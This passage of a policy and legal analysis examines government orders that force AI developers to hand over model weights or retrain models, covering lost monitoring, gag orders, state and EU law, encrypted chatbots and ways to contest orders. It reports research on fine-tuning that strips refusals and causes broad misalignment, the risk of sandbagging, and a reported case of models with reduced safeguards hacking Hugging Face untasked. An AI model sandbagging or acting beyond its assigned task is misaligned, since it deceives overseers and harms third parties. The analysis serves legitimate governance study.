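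Intelligence agencies have lost valuable files before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had developed. The next month, hackers whom the US government linked to North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft could fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, but nobody can issue a fix that makes stolen weights stop working.

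### Usage restrictions and monitoring

Contract terms bind only the parties to the contract. An agency that obtains weights under an order has not agreed to any such terms, although the order itself may limit what the agency can do. If officials ignore those limits, Harrow cannot cut off their access by suspending an account, because the agency has its own copy of the weights.

A copy of the weights also comes without the monitoring that developers increasingly rely on. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards that range from isolated test environments to monitoring after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. An agency could run something similar, but it would have to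 find the processors and staff, and it would be monitoring its own use of the model.

For some dangers, monitoring is the main safeguard a developer has. OpenAI thinks tests before release are a poor way to deal with influence operations, in which someone uses a model to manipulate public opinion, and that monitoring afterwards may work better. Governments run influence operations too, and if one used its own copy of an OpenAI model for this, OpenAI could not monitor it.

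The copy would also miss later repairs unless officials installed them. Anthropic planned to look for new jailbreaks in its users' traffic and quickly retrain the filters that block them, but that search would not include traffic from a copy on a closed network.

Askell and colleagues write that Claude need not be the last line of defence against misuse, because Anthropic and its business customers can have their own safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards may be gone when an agency runs a copy of the model on its own machines, so more depends on the model's refusals. Removing refusals from that copy is therefore riskier than removing them from a model that Anthropic still hosts and monitors.

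### What further training does to trained safeguards

Experiments on open-weight models show that refusals are easy to weaken. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested this on 15 models. In one experiment, training OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on a single prompt raised the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 13% to 93% across 44 categories of harm. The prompt concerned only one kind of harm, but refusals weakened in the other categories too. These were fairly small models, and the researchers were trying to break the safeguards. A developer trying to remove only one refusal would probably preserve more of the others, but it would have to test many categories to be sure.

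Further training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose replies contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. On eight selected questions about unrelated subjects, the retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as praising AI rule over humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

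The researchers trained another copy on similar flawed code, but had the user in each example explain that the code was for a computer security class. The wider change in behaviour did not appear. So the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about why the model is producing flawed code, as well as on the code itself. Askell and colleagues prefer explanations to bare rules for a similar reason, which is that training Claude in one narrow behaviour often affects its conduct more broadly.

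If that is right, secrecy could make a build order more dangerous. Engineers who are told only to remove a refusal can't put the agency's purpose, such as analysing hostile software, into their training examples. This is an inference from the security-class comparison, as nobody has published an experiment on it.

Developers can repair some of the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples could restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. Some safeguards are harder to remove than refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) filtered dangerous biology out of a model's original training data. The model then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, so an agency that wanted to restore this knowledge would need far more than a quick retraining. The model could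 still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

A less obvious risk is that a retrained model might stop refusing but do the work badly. OpenAI lists a related problem, sandbagging, as a subject for further research. A model that sandbags performs quite differently in safety or capability tests than in real use.

Training that penalises open refusals might have a similar result, with the model accepting a request and then doing the work poorly. An agency might then rely on a worse analysis of intercepted messages than the model could have produced. After an open refusal, the analyst would at least know to do the work another way. The agency therefore has a practical reason to ask the developer what its model is likely to object to, and to test for poor work as well as refusals.

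### Openness under a gag order

Suppose Harrow's website promises that every version of its model refuses to profile private individuals. That statement becomes false once Harrow completes a secret version that does profile them. A gag order normally requires Harrow to stay silent, not to lie, but the false statement is already public. Leaving it up misleads people, and taking it down may reveal the order.

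Vague wording can keep a developer's public statements true even under a secret order, but it makes them less informative. The exception for specialised models in *Claude's Constitution* would be true whether or not Anthropic had ever received such an order, so readers can't tell from it whether one exists.

Anthropic promises to disclose when it has redacted something from its public risk reports. If a government order forbids it to reveal that anything is missing, it has to break either the promise or the law. The company might avoid the conflict by omitting the subject entirely, because its reports cover publicly deployed models and certain models that it uses internally, and a model that it delivers to a single agency may be neither.

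Outside reviewers may not solve this. They receive a nearly complete report under the policy, but Anthropic may remove whatever the law prohibits it from sharing. A reviewer could therefore approve the report without knowing that a less restricted version of the model was running elsewhere.

### Which promises are legally binding

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the *Preparedness Framework* are mostly voluntary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI, notes that company frameworks like these have since served as a foundation for legislation.

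| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new or substantially modified frontier model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Similar duties; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
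| The EU's AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; protect models against theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A signatory that breaks the Code can no longer use it to show compliance, but its binding duties come from the Act.

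SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes for that law, which for OpenAI is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the place for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53, so at both companies the more ambitious promises are harder to enforce. SB 53 still forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever they appear, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

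Whether an order excuses a breach depends on who issued it. A valid US federal order overrides any state law that conflicts with it. SB 53 itself also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and allows redactions for national security. If the order comes under the Defense Production Act, that Act protects companies that comply from penalties as well as damages.

The developer still has to obey the rest of the law. An order to build a secret model might excuse Harrow from describing that model, but not from reporting on its public models. SB 53 probably applies to the secret model too, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Harrow would therefore need to explain the gap in its reports as far as the gag order allowed.

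If an official merely threatens Harrow and Harrow drops a safeguard promised in its framework, California could still fine the company, because informal pressure doesn't override SB 53. But SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and it doesn't distinguish between contracts signed willingly and those signed under threat. A developer that gives in to the Pentagon would therefore be wise to get the demand written into the contract.

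Foreign orders give much weaker protection. A British or Australian notice does not override California law. An American order would not excuse a breach of the AI Act either. But a version built only for an American agency may fall outside the Act, because Harrow never places it on the European market. If Harrow changed the standard model that Europeans use, the Act would apply in full. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model covered by the Act if further training materially changes the model's capabilities in a way that undermines the case for accepting the risk.

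### A secret order to Harrow

Suppose a US intelligence agency serves Harrow with a secret order that survives every legal challenge. Harrow must train a version of its model that refuses fewer requests to analyse and write malicious software, and install it on the agency's classified network. The agency says it wants to understand attacks on American power stations.

The order causes problems inside Harrow even before the company hands over the model. Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and use AI to detect training that is out of line with Claude's constitution. If Harrow had a similar system, it would flag the secret training run. The few engineers with clearance would have to exempt the run or hide it from the colleagues who investigate alerts. Either way, they would create a gap in the monitoring that a dishonest employee could later exploit.

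Testing would suffer too. Harrow normally asks dozens of specialists to attack a new model, but only two of them have security clearances. Those two confirm that the modified model now writes malicious software and still refuses to help with nerve agents. They don't have time to test it for the broader changes in behaviour that Betley and colleagues found, or to check whether it covertly does poor work.

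Harrow then installs the model. The classified network has no connection to the internet, which helps protect the weights from theft but may be less effective at containing the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity test, and that nobody had told them to target the platform. A network with no physical link to the internet would be harder to escape. But a model that misbehaved inside it would be among some of the government's most sensitive computers, without Harrow's team monitoring it.

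Over the next year, another office at the agency starts using the model to write software that breaks into phones, and later to draft messages for fake social media accounts. Both uses may be lawful, but they break Harrow's published usage restrictions, and Harrow's staff don't learn about them. The staff also find and fix a jailbreak in the standard model, but the agency delays the update because its security team has to approve new software.

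Harrow also has to publish its next risk report. Under a policy like Anthropic's, at least 200 employees would see the full text, and most of them have no clearance, so Harrow leaves the secret model out of the version they read. An engineer who thinks the model is dangerous could normally report it to California's attorney general under SB 53's whistleblower protections. But giving a state official classified details could be a crime, so the engineer would have to go to the agency's inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee instead.

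Harrow could end the year without clearly breaking any law. Its security promises concern unauthorised access, its usage restrictions bind only its customers, and its silence is due to national-security rules. A customer who relied on those promises would still be badly mistaken about who could use Harrow's technology and for what.

### The case for state custody

Some people would rather have powerful weights held by a government than by a company. Governments have vetted staff, counterintelligence services and decades of experience running isolated networks. Nevo and colleagues judged that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national-security agencies to do so. A state facility might be the only place that could withstand another state's best hackers.

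This is a good argument for moving the weights but not for copying them. If the government held the only copy, thieves would have a single, well-defended target. But the developer would then have to run its business on the government's machines or stop selling the model. The most likely orders would leave the developer's copy in place and create another.

The accountability argument starts from the weakness of voluntary promises. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks third parties should govern frontier developers. Askell and colleagues include Anthropic and its employees among those who might use AI to seize power illegitimately. Unlike a company, an agency has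 an inspector general, answers to Congress and can lose a constitutional case.

A state can check a developer without taking the weights, however, since inspectors can do much of their work on the developer's premises. Officials who hold the weights can also use the model, and their overseers can't ask about a programme they haven't heard of. From 1945 to 1975, American telegraph companies secretly gave the National Security Agency and its predecessors copies of international telegrams. Congress didn't investigate until 1975. It has since created permanent intelligence committees and the surveillance court, so a similar programme would be harder to hide today, but oversight of secret orders still depends on officials disclosing them.

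State custody would be safer if the body that stored the weights were separate from the agencies that wanted to use them. The United States tried this with nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress created a civilian commission to hold them, and in 1948 President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody. But over the next two decades, presidents transferred almost the whole stockpile to the military.

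## How developers can limit or contest an order

A production order covers only what a company has, so a developer's most dependable protection is to keep less data. Harrow can do this fairly easily with its users' conversations, but it needs its weights to run its business, so it has to control who can copy them and be ready to go to court quickly.

### Keeping fewer conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps business customers' API prompts and replies for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and longer if the law requires it. A warrant served 40 days after an exchange will usually yield no record of it. But the data must be deleted before anyone asks for it. A preservation request stops deletion for one account, and the order in the New York Times case stopped it for most ChatGPT users.

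Some business customers have a zero-retention contract, under which the developer keeps no prompts or replies after processing them. The New York Times order did not affect these customers, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. Even under these contracts, OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Features that store files or conversations don't qualify for zero retention, and consumer ChatGPT plans never have, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

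Zero retention also makes it harder to catch someone who spreads an attack over many sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both introducing a compromise. In Anthropic's version, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans them for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns the type and severity of a problem, but its staff don't see the conversation.

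Investigators then have to ask the customer, not OpenAI, for the chats. If they suspect a bank of fraud, they can serve the bank with a grand jury subpoena, and a subpoena is easier to get than the warrant OpenAI would demand. The bank would at least know about the subpoena and could contest it. OpenAI would still hold its safety signals, such as a record that an account triggered a severe warning about biological weapons, which would interest investigators. It is unclear whether a court would treat that record as the contents of communications, which normally require a warrant, or as an ordinary account record.

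### A chatbot its operator cannot read

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end of a conversation can read it. That protects messages between two people, but a chatbot's developer is usually one of the ends, as Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) points out. Some companies address this by running the model in sealed hardware, a part of a server designed so that even the server's owner can't read the data inside.

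Meta announced such a system, Incognito Chat, in May 2026 for its chatbot in WhatsApp and its own AI app. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains how the underlying technology works:

1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that it is running the real WhatsApp app without identifying the user.
2. It connects through a relay that an outside company, currently Fastly, operates. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but can't read the message. Meta receives the encrypted message without the address.
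3. The phone asks the server to prove what software it is running. The server's chip signs a fingerprint of the software, and the phone checks it against a public log, which Cloudflare currently hosts. If they don't match, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone and the sealed hardware agree on a temporary key that Meta doesn't have. The model decrypts the prompt inside the hardware, writes a reply and encrypts it.
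5. The hardware keeps no access to the conversation once the session ends.

Outside experts have tested these claims. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and that Meta fixed the serious ones before launch. Another firm warned that users stay anonymous only if Meta and the relay operator do not work together. A court could order both to disclose what they have, which might identify the sender of an encrypted message but would not decrypt it.

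The public log is more doubtful. In May the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it and found that 30 had never moved past their starting state and 10 had not been set up. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) notes that this raises doubts about whether outsiders could verify the system at the time, but doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

The hardware is also vulnerable. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly broken into sealed hardware. Some of the links between Meta's graphics processors are unencrypted, and Meta relies partly on nobody selling equipment to tap them. An intelligence agency may be able to build its own, but it would still have to work out which machine was handling its target's chat, which the relay is meant to conceal.

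### What a court could still get

If a judge ordered Meta to produce a suspect's past Incognito chats, Meta would have no chats to hand over. It could supply account records, and Fastly might have connection data. The suspect's phone is a better source because it may contain screenshots or copied text. Meta has also promised users an in-app log of what they send to the sealed hardware, and police who unlock the phone might find that log useful.

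A preservation order wouldn't help, because Meta never has a readable copy to preserve. To start keeping chats, Meta would have to change the software, so the government would need a build order. The system's design makes such an order hard to carry out secretly. Phones should refuse to connect to altered software unless it appears in the public log, where researchers could find it. Meta also can't easily send one suspect to an altered server, so the change would probably expose everyone. Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses should rule out such an order, but a British minister could argue that it was proportionate.

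The most obvious way around these protections is through the app. Meta writes the software that checks the server, so a government could order it to release a version that skips the check or sends a copy of each message elsewhere. Researchers might also notice this, but only if they were looking for it. Incognito Chat therefore protects well against a warrant for old conversations, but much less against a government willing to order a new version of WhatsApp.

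### The case against unreadable chats

Police already complain that encrypted messaging puts evidence out of reach, even when they have a warrant. Christakis and Swire expect them to say the same about chatbots and to cite recent cases. One is the Tumbler Ridge case in Canada, in which OpenAI did not alert the police and now faces wrongful-death lawsuits. Meta runs safety filters inside the sealed hardware. These filters can refuse a request or temporarily block a user, but they don't send their findings outside it.

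When a developer can't read its users' chats, the authorities could lose more from the reports it no longer sends than from the warrants it can't fulfill. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation cases and received 146 government requests for content. It could not have made most of those reports if it had been unable to read the chats. Incognito Chat launched without image uploads, so it probably prevents fewer reports than these figures suggest.

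Defenders of encryption reply that thieves and foreign spies can also reach stored conversations, without a court order. OpenAI says organised criminals and state intelligence services try to break into its systems. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and copied information the companies held for court-ordered surveillance. Christakis and Swire add that police have plenty of other evidence, such as location records, cloud backups and data about who contacts whom.

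That reply is more convincing after a crime, when detectives have a suspect and a phone to search, than before one, when a conversation may be the only warning. Developers also have a self-interested reason to like encryption. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew about a user, and a company that can't read chats knows very little. Even so, the risk of theft affects every user and dangerous conversations are rare, so an optional private mode seems reasonable, even though people planning violence can choose it too.

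### Splitting control of the weights

Harrow can't delete its weights, but it can make sure that no single employee is able to release them. It would encrypt every stored copy and divide the key among several people. The usual method comes from a 1979 paper by the cryptographer Adi Shamir. Suppose Harrow wants any three of five officers to be able to recover the key, *s*. It picks random numbers *a* and *b* and forms the curve

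*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*²

Each officer gets one point on the curve. Three points determine the curve, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two officers together learn nothing. (Real systems do the arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime.)

The servers that run the model still need decrypted weights, so Harrow would have to protect those servers separately. One simple measure is to limit how fast data can leave them. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes more than two days, which gives someone time to notice the copying.

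None of this would defeat a valid order, because the order binds Harrow, and Harrow can instruct its officers to combine their shares. If they refuse, a judge can fine the company and jail them for contempt. The Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Rylander* (1983) that a person who can't comply isn't in contempt, but that person must produce evidence of the inability, and courts have little sympathy for people who made compliance impossible themselves. Giving two shares to officers in Zurich would help only if Swiss law stopped them from cooperating, and even then an American judge would probably expect Harrow to try.

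Split control prevents a frightened manager from handing over a copy alone, and police from seizing one by raiding a single office. Several senior people, and presumably Harrow's lawyers, also hear about an order before anyone obeys it, so Harrow has time to go to court first.

### Narrowing an order or asking a judge to cancel it

The easiest way for a developer to limit an order is to negotiate its scope. OpenAI (2025) requires agencies to specify the categories of data and the time period they want, so its staff can send back a demand for "all records". In the second half of 2025, Anthropic provided data in response to both requests for content but only 7 of 20 requests for other account data. Anthropic doesn't give reasons for individual refusals, and some requests may have concerned data it didn't have. If investigators asked Harrow for its weights, it could offer to run their tests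 instead.

If negotiation fails, Harrow can file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel or narrow the order. The available arguments depend on the type of order.

| Order | How Harrow can contest it | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | Motion to quash it as unreasonable or oppressive | Contempt, with daily fines for a company and up to 18 months in jail for a witness |
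| Search warrant for chats | Motion to quash or modify it | Contempt |
| Section 702 directive | Petition to the surveillance court | Contempt |
| Rated order | Written rejection on a ground in the regulations, or a lawsuit | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison if the refusal is wilful |

A company that loses its challenge to an order often can't appeal immediately. In *United States v. Ryan* (1971), the Supreme Court held that someone who receives a subpoena must normally either obey it, or refuse and be held in contempt before appealing. A developer would therefore have to risk a daily fine to have a higher court review the order.

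Users may have better arguments against an order than the company, because the privacy rights are theirs. The court that heard Yahoo's challenge let the company rely on its customers' rights, but in 2017 a federal judge in Seattle refused to let Microsoft do so in a case about secret demands for email. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to tell users about a government request unless the law forbids it. OpenAI says it does so before disclosing anything, or after the gag order expires if there is one. Prosecutors can prevent early notice by persuading a judge that it might endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation.

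### Complying under protest, or refusing

If Harrow received an order under the Defense Production Act, it could do as Rozenshtein expects and obey under protest while seeking a temporary restraining order. The judge would consider whether Harrow is likely to win and whether it faces harm that money can't repair, then weigh the government's needs and the public interest. If the order covers weights, Harrow should ask for the restraining order before it delivers anything. It would argue that a copy would be difficult to recover, and the government would answer that compensation is enough, as it was for Monsanto.

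Harrow would improve its chances by offering the agency an account on its servers while the judge decides, or by depositing an encrypted copy of the weights with the court and keeping the key until the ruling. The agency would then struggle to argue that a week's delay would endanger the country, unless its data were too secret to send to Harrow.

Refusing a rated order outright is a crime only if the refusal is wilful. The Act's fine is trivial for a frontier developer, as is the fine of $200,000 that a general sentencing law may allow for companies, but executives could face up to a year in prison. The president can also ask a court to order compliance, and if Harrow disobeyed the court, the judge could impose daily fines with no fixed limit. Refusal therefore makes sense mainly for a company that is confident the order is unlawful and wants a court to rule on it.

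### Transparency reports and warrant canaries

Developers publish counts of government requests so that outsiders can see roughly how often governments make them and companies comply. Anthropic also counts preservation requests. It received seven in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. The digital-rights group EFF wants AI companies to report bulk orders separately and to promise to fight them in court.

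OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports cover requests for user data, so they have no category for an order to hand over weights or retrain a model. Either company could add a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that it has never received such an order. The company would remove the statement if it stopped being true, and the removal is meant to alert readers.

In a January 2015 report, the discussion site Reddit said that it had never received a national security letter or a foreign-intelligence order. Its next report, in 2016, did not include that statement, and Reddit's chief executive told users that he had been advised not to comment either way. Most people concluded that Reddit had received at least one order, but nobody outside the company could tell what kind or how many.

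No American court has settled whether a company can legally use a warrant canary, a published statement that it has received no secret orders, which it removes when one arrives. Companies argue that a gag order can make them keep quiet but can't make them publish a lie, because the First Amendment limits compelled speech even more strictly than it limits gags. The government can reply that deliberately removing the statement discloses the order as clearly as an announcement would. Anyone who knowingly breaks a national security letter's gag in order to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years. Since 2015, Australia has banned such statements for one kind of order by making it a crime to reveal whether or not a warrant exists for a journalist's phone records.

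Canaries also work only once and are easy to misread, because a company may remove the sentence just because a cautious lawyer advised it. A canary about weights would be more informative than most, since orders for weights are probably very rare. Harrow should still get legal advice before publishing one, because it can't safely wait until an order arrives to decide what to do with the sentence.

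### Proposals for better rules

Most reform proposals predate powerful AI models, but several would apply to them. In 2020 James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security law, recommended that a tribunal of judges and technical experts approve the country's compulsory notices. At present the experts can only advise the Attorney-General. If a notice required a developer to retrain a model, the tribunal could consider whether stopping it from refusing one kind of request would weaken its other refusals. A judge alone would struggle to assess this.

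In 2020 the Senate voted 77–19 for a proposal by Senators Mike Lee and Patrick Leahy to appoint outside lawyers in more Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court cases and show them more of the government's evidence, but it never became law. It would have helped with the problem Yahoo faced when its lawyers had to argue against material they couldn't see. It would not have affected orders under the Defense Production Act, which a developer would challenge in an ordinary court.

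Other proposals would limit how the government uses data it already has. In 2023 a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, recommended that officials get the surveillance court's approval before using Americans' names or other identifiers to search data collected under section 702. This would limit reuse, because officials collected the data by targeting foreigners. A similar rule for weights could borrow from the EU's AI Act, which gives officials access to a model only to evaluate it. But unless someone outside the agency inspected its computers, the rule would depend on trusting the agency to comply.

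Representatives Scott Fitzgerald and Jerrold Nadler have proposed shorter gag orders on demands for customers' data, with notice to the customer once the order ends. The House passed their bill, the NDO Fairness Act, in 2023, but the Senate did not. Delayed notice lets investigators work in secret while a case is active and still lets the public learn of abuses. It would be harder to apply to a secret model that an agency uses for years, because the reason for secrecy might never end.

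Renwick's approach is the most useful of these for weights because an independent body would decide before the company had to act. Limits on reuse and later disclosure help only after the government has a copy. Congress could go further and suspend any order for weights until a judge has heard the developer, while letting the agency use the model through an interface if its need is urgent.
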